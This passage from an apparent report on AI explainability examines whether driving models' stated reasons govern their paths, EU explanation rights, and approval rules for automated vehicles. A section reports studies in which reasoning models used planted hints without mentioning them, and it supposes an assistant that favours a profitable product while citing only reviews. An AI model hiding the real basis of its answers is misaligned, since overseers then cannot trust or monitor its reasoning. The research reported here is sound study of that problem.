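| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.07 to 0.48 m | 0.22 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.48 to 0.64 m | 0.005 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's path went to the side it had stated about nine times in ten. Yet changing the meaning of its stated reason had little effect on the path, less than deleting the reason altogether. A passenger who noticed that the explanations usually matched the car's movements would have been wrong to conclude that they controlled the car, because its driving depended little on what they meant.

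Alpamayo-1.5, a later version of Nvidia's model, responded more consistently to meaning. It had gone through reinforcement learning, unlike the Alpamayo-R1 that Manalu and colleagues tested, and the extra training may have made the path depend more on the text. The largest effect was still only 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras, but losing every camera is about the worst thing that can happen to such a model. By the end of the path the gap reached about two metres, which can matter for a car approaching a crossing. But deleting the reason moved the path no further than rewording it did, which suggests that the model could usually plan much the same path from the pictures alone.

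The figures for left and right may make Nvidia's models look worse than they are. Both Alpamayo models went to the stated side about as often as chance would predict, but many of their sentences describe a small nudge round an obstacle. A car that nudges left and returns to its lane on a right-hand bend will finish to the right. Nvidia's check follows the steering along the path instead of looking only at the end, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Still, anyone relying on the 0.85 should want to know why an outside test came out so differently.

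The KAIST team also erased from the pictures the object a model had named as its reason, along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. The new explanations never mentioned the missing object, so the models were not simply repeating stock phrases. However, the driving did not always match the new explanation. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 had moved right for a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would move left for another vehicle, but its path hardly changed.

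*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell which objects matter. In one example, a car drives through a green light past a pedestrian waiting by the crosswalk and a parked vehicle. The light is the reason the car keeps going, the pedestrian would matter only if she stepped out, and the parked vehicle is irrelevant. On 7,285 questions of this kind, the best of 13 models scored 70.6%, compared with about 46% for guessing. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9%, perhaps partly because the researchers counted any answer they couldn't parse as wrong.

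Path error and correct answers about causes were almost uncorrelated (−0.1) across the 13 models, but with so few models, the true correlation could be fairly strong in either direction. When the researchers gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons, its path stayed the same. They tested this in only one scene, so the KAIST results are a better guide.

Some researchers now train systems directly to give faithful reasons. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a planner trained on about 100,000 driving scenarios from the United States and tested on about 20,000 from Germany. During training, a second model criticised unfaithful reasons. The team used Google's Gemini to score faithfulness, so the scores depend on how well Gemini can judge another model's reasons.

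### Hints that assistants don't mention

Assistants increasingly run on reasoning models, which write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is far longer than any explanation Alexa's "why" feature gave, and it looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether it is one.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once with a hint and once without. The hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A, or an answer hidden in the data attached to the question. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint. Averaged over six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of the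 cases where it switched, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

The chains that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so the models were not leaving it out to save space. Both models also mentioned hints less often on harder questions. Further training that rewarded correct answers initially raised the rate of mentions, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

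The same design would add a step to the test of the assistant that ordered the £8 batteries. If changing the profit on each pack changed which pack the assistant ordered, the tester could check whether it cited profit in its working or only the good reviews.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) found unfaithful reasoning without planting anything. The researchers asked models whether one river is longer than another, then asked the reverse, and did the same with other comparisons. Some models answered yes to both questions and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini, a small model, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. A model can therefore do very well on one test of faithfulness and badly on another.

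Whether a model writes down a hint also depends on how difficult the task is. A model can adopt an answer suggested by a professor without any working, so it doesn't need to mention the hint. In August 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, repeated the experiment with clues that models could use only by working through several steps. The models then nearly always wrote out the steps. In December 2025 OpenAI published tests of what it calls monitorability, the extent to which someone reading a model's reasoning can predict its behaviour, and found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had decreased.

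These results make a chain of thought more useful for finding a problem than for ruling one out. If an assistant's working includes "the £8 pack earns us more", an investigator has a strong lead. If it mentions only reviews, she learns very little about whether profit played a part. Many users also see only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out the relevant sentence.

### What the sentence about the pedestrian is worth

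The explanation "slowing for the pedestrian" is fairly good evidence that the model detected a pedestrian, because the KAIST models consistently stopped mentioning objects that were no longer there. It is much weaker evidence that the pedestrian caused the braking. A model might, for example, mention a visible pedestrian in 90% of the cases where she caused the braking and in 60% of the cases where something else did. If both possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand, the explanation would raise the probability that she was the cause only from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%.

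Engineers with the stored footage and the right version of the software can do better:

| Test | Result that supports the sentence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Look for the pedestrian in the footage | She is there | The car may have slowed for the light |
| Compare the sentence with the path | The path slows down | The same |
| Erase her and run the model again | The path no longer slows | The edit may have disturbed the picture in some other way |
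| Erase her, then the light, then both | Only erasing her makes a difference | The result may not hold in other scenes |
| Keep the picture and change the sentence | The path changes with the meaning | The pedestrian may have had no effect except through the sentence, or the sentence may have been wrong about her |

If a self-driving car's stated reason for stopping is a woman in its view, the most direct test is to erase her from the input and check whether the car still stops. This test can miss her influence if the red light alone would have stopped the car, so engineers should also erase the light by itself, and then erase both together.

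A driving model's stated reasons may be accurate even if changing the sentence does not change the path. A speedometer needle doesn't make a car go faster, but drivers can rely on it because the wheels that move the car also move the needle, and because the manufacturer has checked it against real speeds. The equivalent check for a driving model would be to remove each stated cause from the scene and measure the share of cases in which the path changes as the sentence implies. Manalu and colleagues compared the paths and sentences by eye and described cases where they did not match, but did not report that share. A company that wanted passengers to believe its car's reasons could measure it on thousands of recorded scenes, and would have to do so again whenever it retrained the model.

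## Legal rights to an explanation

A company can test the explanations its car gives and keep the results private, so outsiders depend on what the law requires it to disclose. The European Union has gone further than most governments, passing a data protection law in 2016 and an AI law in 2024. People often describe both as giving a "right to an explanation". The right is fairly strong for someone whose credit application a computer has rejected, but much weaker for someone hit by a self-driving car or puzzled by a voice assistant.

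### The GDPR's "meaningful information"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, gives people rights against organisations that process data about them. Four of its articles bear on explanations:

- Article 13 lists what an organisation must tell people when it collects data from them.
- Article 14 does the same for data that it gets from somewhere else.
- Article 15 lets people ask what data an organisation holds about them and get a copy.
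- Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree.

Article 22 allows exceptions if a contract makes the automated decision necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly agrees. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

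Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation require a company that makes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 describes to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the likely consequences. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, in the preamble, which includes a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals are not binding on their own.

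### Goodman and Flaxman against Wachter

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, both at Oxford, argued that the GDPR's phrase about "meaningful information" would create a right to explanation. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how a person's data related to the prediction, for example which facts counted most.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, also at Oxford, replied with a paper arguing that no such right exists in the GDPR. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining why it reached a particular decision. A bank can tell every applicant in advance that its software considers income and debts, but it can't tell one applicant that her debts were the reason for her refusal until after the decision.

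Wachter and colleagues thought the GDPR promised only the general account. Articles 13 and 14 apply when an organisation obtains the data, usually before there is any decision to explain, and Article 15 uses the same words. They also noted that some drafts had contained an explicit right to an explanation, which the legislators moved to recital 71. The recital's list of safeguards otherwise nearly matches the one in Article 22, which suggested that the legislators had left the right out of the binding text on purpose.

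The main counterargument was that people can't contest a decision effectively without knowing the reasons for it, so a right to contest is worth little without a right to an explanation. Courts were moving in this direction before the EU's highest court ruled on the question. *Transparency on Paper, Black Box in Practice*, Della Valentina's 2026 legal study of Alexa, cites a Dutch appeal court's 2023 judgment in cases about the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola as a sign that the right existed.

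### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian woman, identified in court papers as CK, wanted a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment, and the agency replied that this was a trade secret.

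The agency had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It had also given her a score that showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment that cost her the contract. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this information was not enough, but the authority enforcing the judgment decided that the agency had already complied. CK sued again, and a Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the agency had to tell her.

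In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the CJEU settled the dispute largely in favour of Goodman and Flaxman, at least for decisions that meet the conditions of Article 22. The court held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of the result it produced for them. It accepted the argument that people need to understand the reasons for a decision before they can contest it.

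### What the company has to say

Under the ruling, a company must explain, briefly and in plain language, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. Providing an algorithm, a complex formula or a description of every step doesn't meet this standard. A company can't avoid the duty by saying that its system is too complicated. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far the result would have changed with different data.

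Suppose applicants need 600 points and CK has 570. The agency reruns its program, changing one fact each time. An address in another district adds 45 points, and being five years older adds 10. The agency could then tell her that she would have passed with the other address. A company can give this kind of explanation even if its model is a black box, because nobody has to read the network's weights to produce it.

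The word "actually" also rules out a reason that is plausible but unfaithful. If the address decided the result, the agency can't comply by citing her age. But a true statement of this kind can still mislead, because the company chooses which changes to report. It might tell CK that a higher income would have helped and omit the address, which would be more embarrassing to disclose.

The Vienna court wanted CK to be able to check the explanation herself. Its expert proposed giving her the formula, the value she received for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The CJEU did not require all this, so someone in CK's position may have to rely on a regulator or a court to check whether the explanation is true.

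When a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person requesting the explanation may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

The right still depends on Article 22. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, the CJEU had already read that article broadly in 2023, when it held that an automated credit score can itself be a decision if lenders rely heavily on it. The ruling did not extend the article to decisions with trivial effects.

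### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to how much harm they could do. A system can count as high-risk because of its use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and Annex III of the Act lists these uses. It can also count as high-risk because it is a safety component of a product covered by the laws in Annex I. Three articles deal with explanation or disclosure:

| | Who must inform whom | What they must provide | Applies from |
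|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | The maker of a high-risk system informs the organisation using it, called the deployer | A design and instructions that let the deployer interpret the output | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
| Article 50 | The maker of a system that talks to people informs those people | Notice that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
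| Article 86 | The deployer informs a person seriously affected by its decision | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements | 2 August 2026, but see below |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set the later dates for Article 13 when it postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Article 50 also requires makers to mark synthetic sound, pictures, video and text, and the Omnibus gave them until 2 December 2026 to comply for systems already on the market. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms that the Omnibus did not postpone the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI.

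Article 86 of the EU AI Act is closest to what most people mean by a right to an explanation. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it covers decisions that a human makes with a system's help. If a bank employee refuses a loan after considering a system's score, the applicant can ask what part the score played. But the article covers only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

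The Omnibus postponed until December 2027 the rules that determine which Annex III systems are high-risk, but it did not postpone Article 86. It is therefore doubtful whether anyone can use the right to an explanation before then.

### An Alexa user asks why

Suppose a woman in Italy asks Alexa to order a second pack of painkillers and it refuses. The next day it suggests a brand of vitamins. She asks Amazon to explain the refusal and the suggestion.

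A user of Amazon's voice assistant can start with her own data. Voice recordings are personal data, so Article 15 of the GDPR entitles her to a copy of them and to know what Amazon uses them for. Della Valentina reports that when the legal scholar Guido Noto La Diega made such a request, he received hundreds of spreadsheets that were hard to decipher, but not the profile Amazon had inferred from his data. Della Valentina also found that Amazon's Italian privacy notice gave only examples of its purposes, although the GDPR requires a full list. One request and one reading of a notice can't show how Amazon treats everybody, but the German researchers who built CheckMyVA had similar trouble with Amazon's files.

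To learn why Alexa refused, the woman would need the right to meaningful information about the logic, which depends on Article 22. Going without a second pack of painkillers has no legal effect on her and probably no similarly significant one. Della Valentina concludes that the GDPR is the wrong tool for getting Alexa's decisions explained. This is right for most requests, but if Alexa turned down a purchase on credit after an automated check, she would have much the same claim as CK.

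In 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, issued guidelines on voice assistants. They apply an EU privacy rule under which a company may process a spoken request without consent in order to carry it out, but needs consent to use the recording for other purposes. The Board counted advertising among those purposes. It also wanted assistants to give privacy information aloud to all users, not only the account holder, and to let people exercise their rights by voice command.

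She can therefore ask whether she agreed to this use of her recordings. Article 21 of the GDPR also allows her to object to direct marketing, and Amazon would then have to stop using her data for it. That would end the suggestions without telling her why Alexa had picked vitamins. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish the main criteria behind their recommendations, but general criteria wouldn't explain the vitamin suggestion either.

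The AI Act adds little. Article 50 would entitle her to know that Alexa is an AI system, which she already knows. The notice would be more useful to the salon employee who took a call from Google's Duplex. Della Valentina thinks the older Alexa is very unlikely to be high-risk, but Alexa+ might be. News reports of its launch said it responded to the user's tone of voice, and Annex III's list of high-risk systems includes those that recognise emotions from biometric data.

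This is uncertain because it rests on a news report and Amazon has not published the technical details. If Alexa+ judges a user's mood only from her words, it probably doesn't count as emotion recognition under the Act. The European Commission was still working on the classification rules in July 2026, when it issued draft guidelines that the law firm Paul, Weiss summarizes in *Next stop on the digital omnibus*.

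Even if the system were classed as high-risk, she might not get an answer. Article 13 is for deployers, and the Act doesn't count someone using a system at home as one. Della Valentina considers an Article 86 claim unlikely too, though easier than one under the GDPR, because the wording of Article 86 gives some weight to her own view of whether the effect is harmful.

### Why the Act mostly leaves out cars

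Software that steers and brakes a car is plainly a safety component, but the AI Act's high-risk rules do not directly apply to it in full, because the Act's Annex I has two sections. Simmons & Simmons' *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's overview, therefore overstates the Act's direct effect on driving software when it calls the Act a central element of the EU's rules for self-driving cars.

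Products in Section A, such as lifts and toys, must meet the Act's own requirements. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note from another law firm, Cuatrecasas, ties the August 2028 date to this section. Section B covers products such as cars and aircraft, which already need approval from specialised authorities, and the legislators did not want to add a second approval system. Section B includes the law on type approval, which is an authority's permission to sell a type of vehicle.

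Article 2(2) of the Act, as the European Union amended it in 2026, applies only a few provisions to high-risk systems in Section B products. These provisions cover classification, testing in real conditions, changes to other laws, and later review of the Act. Articles 13, 50 and 86 do not apply. Even without this restriction, Article 86 wouldn't have helped, because it is limited to Annex III and exempts the entry there that mentions road traffic.

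The Act can still affect cars indirectly. It amended the EU's vehicle laws so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements, including those on transparency, "into account" when it writes new rules for AI safety components. This leaves the Commission a good deal of freedom. The Omnibus was stricter when it moved machinery into Section B, requiring the Commission to add matching safety requirements to the machinery law in time for August 2028.

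An in-car voice assistant that only plays music and finds restaurants isn't a safety component, so the exclusion doesn't cover it and the driver is entitled to the Article 50 notice.

### A pedestrian asks why the car did not stop

Suppose a driverless shuttle in Hamburg hits a pedestrian and breaks her leg. She writes to the operator to ask why the shuttle did not stop.

If the shuttle's cameras recorded her clearly enough to identify her, the footage is personal data, and she can ask for a copy. The operator may have to blur other people's faces. She could also ask for what the software recorded about her, such as a "pedestrian" label and a predicted path. The CJEU noted in CK's case that data a company generates about a person can be personal data. With the footage and these records, she could find out how long she was in view and whether the software had detected her.

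Her request for the reason again depends on Article 22. A driverless shuttle acts without human involvement, so the processing is solely automated. In a car with driver assistance, a human would have been responsible for the driving, and her claim would probably fail on this point. A broken leg also affects her at least as much as losing a phone contract affected CK.

It is unclear whether the shuttle made a decision about her. Recital 71 describes decisions that evaluate "personal aspects" of someone, such as their health, reliability or behaviour. The shuttle's planner needed only the position and speed of an object in the road, and would have treated anyone else in the same place the same way. She could reply that the CJEU reads "decision" broadly and that the software did predict her movements. The credit cases don't settle the point, but the operator probably has the better argument.

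If she won, the operator would have to explain what its software did with her data. It could rerun the software on the footage with one thing changed and tell her, for instance, whether the shuttle would have stopped if she had been wearing a lighter coat. The KAIST researchers ran much the same test on driving models, so even an operator with an end-to-end network could attempt it.

### Evidence in a liability claim

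A pedestrian injured by a self-driving car may not need an explanation of what the car did to be compensated. In Germany, the registered keeper of a vehicle is generally liable for injuries it causes, whether or not anyone was at fault, and the insurer normally pays. She would need more evidence if the insurer blamed her for stepping into the road, or if she wanted to sue the manufacturer.

Courts can often compel a company to produce evidence that it would not hand over on request. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible for a 2019 crash in which a car using Autopilot killed a young woman standing beside a parked vehicle, and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Tesla had said it could not find key data from the crash, but an expert working for the victims' side recovered the data from the car's computer. The law firm Simmons & Simmons expects European disputes to depend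 more on such records too, for example to show whether the system was operating in the conditions it was designed for and whether it warned the driver.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes this kind of evidence easier to get. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A claim by the pedestrian against the shuttle's manufacturer would run like this:

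1. She presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as footage that shows her in view for three seconds while the shuttle kept its speed.
2. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the software's log, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It must protect trade secrets, and can require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form that people can understand.
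3. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the shuttle was defective.
4. If it does comply but the technology is so complex that she still faces excessive difficulty, she has to show only that a defect was likely, or that it probably caused her injury. The court then presumes whichever of these she can't prove.

The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption. The directive lists having to explain the inner workings of an AI system as an example of excessive difficulty for a claimant. The presumptions shift some of the burden created by the black box to the manufacturer. If neither side can say why the network failed to brake, the claimant can still win, whereas under the 1985 directive she would have to prove the defect herself.

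The new directive covers only deaths, injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help the Alexa user find out why she couldn't order painkillers. It also doesn't apply to vehicles put on the market earlier. For those, access to a manufacturer's evidence depends mostly on national court rules. In 2022 the Commission proposed another directive that would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems in fault-based claims, but in 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

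The pedestrian may also not have to argue about the network. The court must presume a defect if she shows that the shuttle failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of injury she suffered, so her case may depend on what the approval rules for automated vehicles require.

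## What approval rules require of automated driving systems

The injured pedestrian in Hamburg can point to a broken safety requirement only if one applied to the shuttle. In Europe such requirements come mainly from type approval, which national authorities grant.

For brakes, the authority can set a maximum stopping distance and needn't know how the brakes work. UN Regulation No. 157, the 2020 regulation on automated lane-keeping, includes some tests of this kind for software. If a slower van cuts in front of the car on a motorway, the car must avoid hitting it whenever the time to collision, measured as the van enters the lane, is greater than

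v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

In this formula, v is the difference in speed in metres per second, and the time to collision is the gap divided by v. The 6 is the braking rate in metres per second squared, and the 0.35 seconds allows for the brakes to take effect. If the van is 10 metres per second slower, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. The requirement doesn't apply if the van's sideways movement was visible for less than 0.72 seconds.

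An inspector can check this on a track without knowing why the software brakes. But the formula covers one manoeuvre on one kind of road, and a taxi in a city also encounters cyclists, roadworks and children. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023), written for the UK Department for Transport, advised against prescriptive rules for approving low-speed automated vehicles because the technology was changing too fast and there was no standard method for showing that it was safe. The report proposed that each company submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, for the regulator to examine. Five, one of the project's partners, had developed self-driving software, so it had some interest in flexible rules.

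### Europe's rules for driverless vehicles

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) set up the first type approval for automated driving systems in Europe. The original version covered vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and cars that park themselves in designated car parks. Approval doesn't give a vehicle the right to drive in any particular place, because each country still regulates its own traffic.

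The manufacturer must define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to work, such as places, weather, times of day and types of road. Limiting the domain is a sensible way to deal with software whose failures are hard to predict, but it works only if the manufacturer knows which conditions matter. For example, Pomerleau discovered only when his van reached a bridge that it relied on grass to the left of the road.

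Within the domain, the assessment uses three kinds of scenario:

| Scenario | Meaning in the regulation | An example for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Foreseeable, non-critical situations | A pedestrian uses a crossing in daylight |
| Critical | Very unlikely conditions, or conditions the system handles badly | Low sun dazzles the cameras as she steps out |
| Failure | A part of the system or vehicle stops working | A camera fails on the way to the crossing |

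The approval authority looks at what the whole vehicle does in each case, so a shuttle with an end-to-end network can pass in the same way as one with a modular system.

The authority also gets a file about the design. Among other things, it must contain an outline of the software architecture, the manufacturer's method of choosing scenarios, the criteria for passing, and a statement that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks. For an end-to-end network, the outline could show most of the system as a single component. The file must also include a "general explanation" of the main design provisions that keep the vehicle safe when something goes wrong.

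The European Commission defined an unreasonable risk as one that is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service, so a shuttle competes with a bus that has a driver. A footnote to the technical requirements suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative target. By the same reasoning that gave RAND its 275 million miles, a fleet would need about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that it met the target:

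2.996 / 10⁻⁷ ≈ 30 million hours

If 1,500 shuttles each ran 12 hours a day, that would take about four and a half years. No manufacturer can do this before approval, so the regulation also requires in-service monitoring, which means collecting and reporting safety data once vehicles are on the road. The manufacturer must also give the approved software an identification number, so that an authority can check whether a car still runs the software it assessed.

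### The public as test subjects

In Eriksson's account, regulators respond to opacity by limiting where the system may drive, judging its overall behaviour instead of its internal mechanisms, and moving much of the testing onto public roads and into the years after approval. He concludes that type approval never resolves the uncertainty. The authorities keep adjusting both the rules and the technology after the vehicles are in use, which turns the public into subjects in "a continuously extended laboratory".

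The 30 million hours support his point about deaths. Medicines have the same problem. A trial with a few thousand patients can't reveal a side effect that affects one person in 50,000, so regulators keep monitoring a drug after it goes on sale. But a pedestrian, unlike a patient, can't refuse to take part. That is a good reason to let her see the results, though not enough reason to ban the shuttle if it is likely to hit fewer people than a bus driver would.

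Tests of overall behaviour also miss some faults. An inspector who checked only whether the car stopped would have passed Motional's experimental planner, which relied on a backup system to avoid hitting a cyclist. With an accurate diagram of the software as well, the inspector might have found the cause. The design file is therefore useful even though it doesn't explain individual decisions.

The choice of test scenarios also matters. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation in Brussels, objected to the draft regulation because its listed tests mostly examined how the vehicle behaved towards other vehicles. The regulation also covers city streets, where pedestrians and cyclists are most at risk.

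### The two UN instruments of June 2026

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body known as WP.29, makes rules for new vehicles under two treaties. Countries that apply a UN Regulation under the 1958 treaty recognise each other's approvals. Under the 1998 treaty, which the United States has joined, the forum issues global technical regulations, and each government decides whether to put them into its own law. On 24 June 2026 the forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems, UN Regulation No. 185 under the 1958 treaty and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 under the 1998 treaty.

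A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives the treaty's members six months to object to Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect in late January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* predicted that the rules would enter into force in about a month, which is wrong for this regulation.

The global regulation will have less direct effect in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and federal standards must be specific and objective. NHTSA (2026), the American road-safety regulator, asked for public comments on the draft to help decide the government's position. The law firm Sidley, in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, thinks the country almost certainly won't copy the text into its own rules. China has gone the other way. Its delegate told the drafting group in January,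 according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026), that China had based its national regulation on the draft and added more detailed provisions. (UNECE is the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, which hosts the forum.)

The UN rules require an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to the law firm Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*. This is stricter than a comparison with average drivers, but nobody publishes a crash rate for competent and careful drivers. If they died in crashes half as often as the average driver, RAND's figure of 275 million miles would double to 550 million. Under a July 2026 proposal for the official guidance, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers should explain how they work out and apply the standard.

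### The safety management system and the safety case

Manufacturers must run a safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding hazards, deciding what to do about them, and checking that those decisions are carried out. The system has to cover the vehicle's whole life, from design to use on the road, and internal and outside auditors inspect it. Uber's engineers, for example, added a one-second delay before emergency braking because of false alarms. A working safety management system would have required someone to record the hazard this delay created and decide whether an operator who might be distracted was an adequate safeguard.

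Sidley calls the safety case the regulation's "center of gravity". A small part of one for the shuttle might look like this:

1. **Claim.** In its permitted area, the shuttle is no more likely to hit a pedestrian than a competent and careful driver is.
2. **Argument.** It detects pedestrians at least 40 metres away in all permitted light and weather, it can stop within 15 metres from its top speed, and a separate system brakes if the main one fails.
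3. **Evidence.** The company supplies detection results from recorded footage, stopping distances from a track, and a record of the backup system's tests.

An assessor can challenge any of these steps, for example by asking whether the footage includes people in wheelchairs. The argument is harder to build for an end-to-end network because there may be no separate detector to test. The rules still allow the company to make its case, but it would have to show that the shuttle stops for pedestrians in a great many varied scenes and give reasons to expect the same in scenes it hasn't tried.

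A safety case explains why the company believes the vehicle is safe, so its value depends on the company's willingness to look for evidence that the vehicle is unsafe. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and had missed the hazard that probably destroyed it. The UN rules try to prevent such failures by letting authorities demand demonstrations, audits and extra tests.

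However, they give the authorities few numbers to work with. The draft that Sidley examined says that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", without a formula like the one for the van. When the forum discussed the drafts in March, Japan's representative said that they relied more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to UNECE. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, whose members license drivers and register vehicles, backed this approach, preferring performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones (AAMVA, 2026). But the van formula is also a performance-based requirement, because it sets the result and leaves the design to the manufacturer. Supporters of performance-based rules could therefore ask for more such formulas where researchers can agree on them, and use the safety case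 for everything else.

In September 2026 the UK, which helped write Regulation 185, listed requirements in it that had no specific provision for assessing them, and assessments that matched no requirement. Each authority could fill these gaps in its own way, but manufacturers might then seek approval from the least demanding one, since an approval from one country counts in the others.

### Testing and monitoring

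Manufacturers have to combine simulation, track tests and drives on real roads. Simulation can cover thousands of variations on a scene, but a flaw in the simulator could hide a flaw in the car, so the company must show that its simulator is credible. For example, it might show that a car that stops 3.1 metres from a dummy on the track stops 3.3 metres from it in a simulation of the same scene. If the simulated car stopped two metres further away than the real one, an assessor should distrust every near miss in the simulator.

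Once the vehicles are in use, the manufacturer must monitor them, investigate safety problems and report them to the authorities. Each vehicle must also have a data storage system for automated driving. According to Sidley's account of the draft, the system must provide the data in standard formats, and the manufacturer must explain how to interpret it. In Tempe, investigators depended on Uber to explain what the entries in its data meant. The new duty would give investigators a right to that help, though it wouldn't make every internal step of a network meaningful.

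Serious crashes are too rare to reveal a problem quickly, so regulators also want earlier warning signs. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on how well simple measurements separate crashes from normal driving, using recordings of human drivers that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832, where 1 is perfect and guessing scores 0.5. A score of 0.883 means a randomly chosen crash looks more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. That is accurate enough to compare two versions of a company's software over many miles, but normal driving is so much more common than crashing that most individual alarms would be false. Driverless cars may also have warning signs that human drivers don't.

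### Who gets to see the reports

In *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving*, Antonio Avenoso (2026), executive director of the European Transport Safety Council, complained that in Europe, manufacturers' reports of system failures, dangerous behaviour and near-collisions go to national approval authorities and stay confidential. Avenoso wants a European road safety agency to collect the data, investigate serious crashes independently and publish its findings.

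He was writing about driver assistance, particularly new systems that can overtake without any input from the driver. The complaint probably applies to driverless vehicles as well, because manufacturers' reports under Regulation 2022/1426 also go to the approval authorities. Confidentiality might encourage companies to report near misses, just as pilots report their own mistakes more freely under confidential schemes. But it is a weak reason to withhold crash reports, because companies have to file those anyway.

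The United States has no federal approval for automated driving systems, but outsiders can learn more about crashes there than in Europe. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving and some driver assistance, and it publishes the reports. These reports made the studies by Jang and the IIHS researchers possible, despite the blacked-out passages. A European researcher would have nothing similar to work from. The American requirement rests on an order that the agency can change, so it is less secure than it looks. In 2026 NHTSA asked the White House budget office to approve the reporting for another three years, in a "streamlined" form meant to reduce the burden on companies. The first notice of the plan drew 14 comments.

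NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and will take comments until July 2027. Possible chapters include safety management systems and safety cases, the two main parts of the UN rules. In February a member of Congress introduced a bill to replace differing state rules with a federal framework.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to authorise a vehicle before it can legally drive itself. The test compares the vehicle with careful and competent human drivers. *Automated Vehicles*, a Department for Transport consultation document, sets out draft safety principles. According to the department, ministers must consider these principles when they authorise a vehicle, and must assess every year how well the whole self-driving fleet is meeting them. The government plans to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

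The Act also deals with the problem that Cruise exposed. A company that gives the regulator false safety information, or withholds information it should have provided, can commit a crime, and so can the managers responsible. Government inspectors will investigate incidents to find their causes without assigning blame, much as the NTSB does.

| | Check before use | Safety standard | Position in late 2026 |
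|---|---|---|---|
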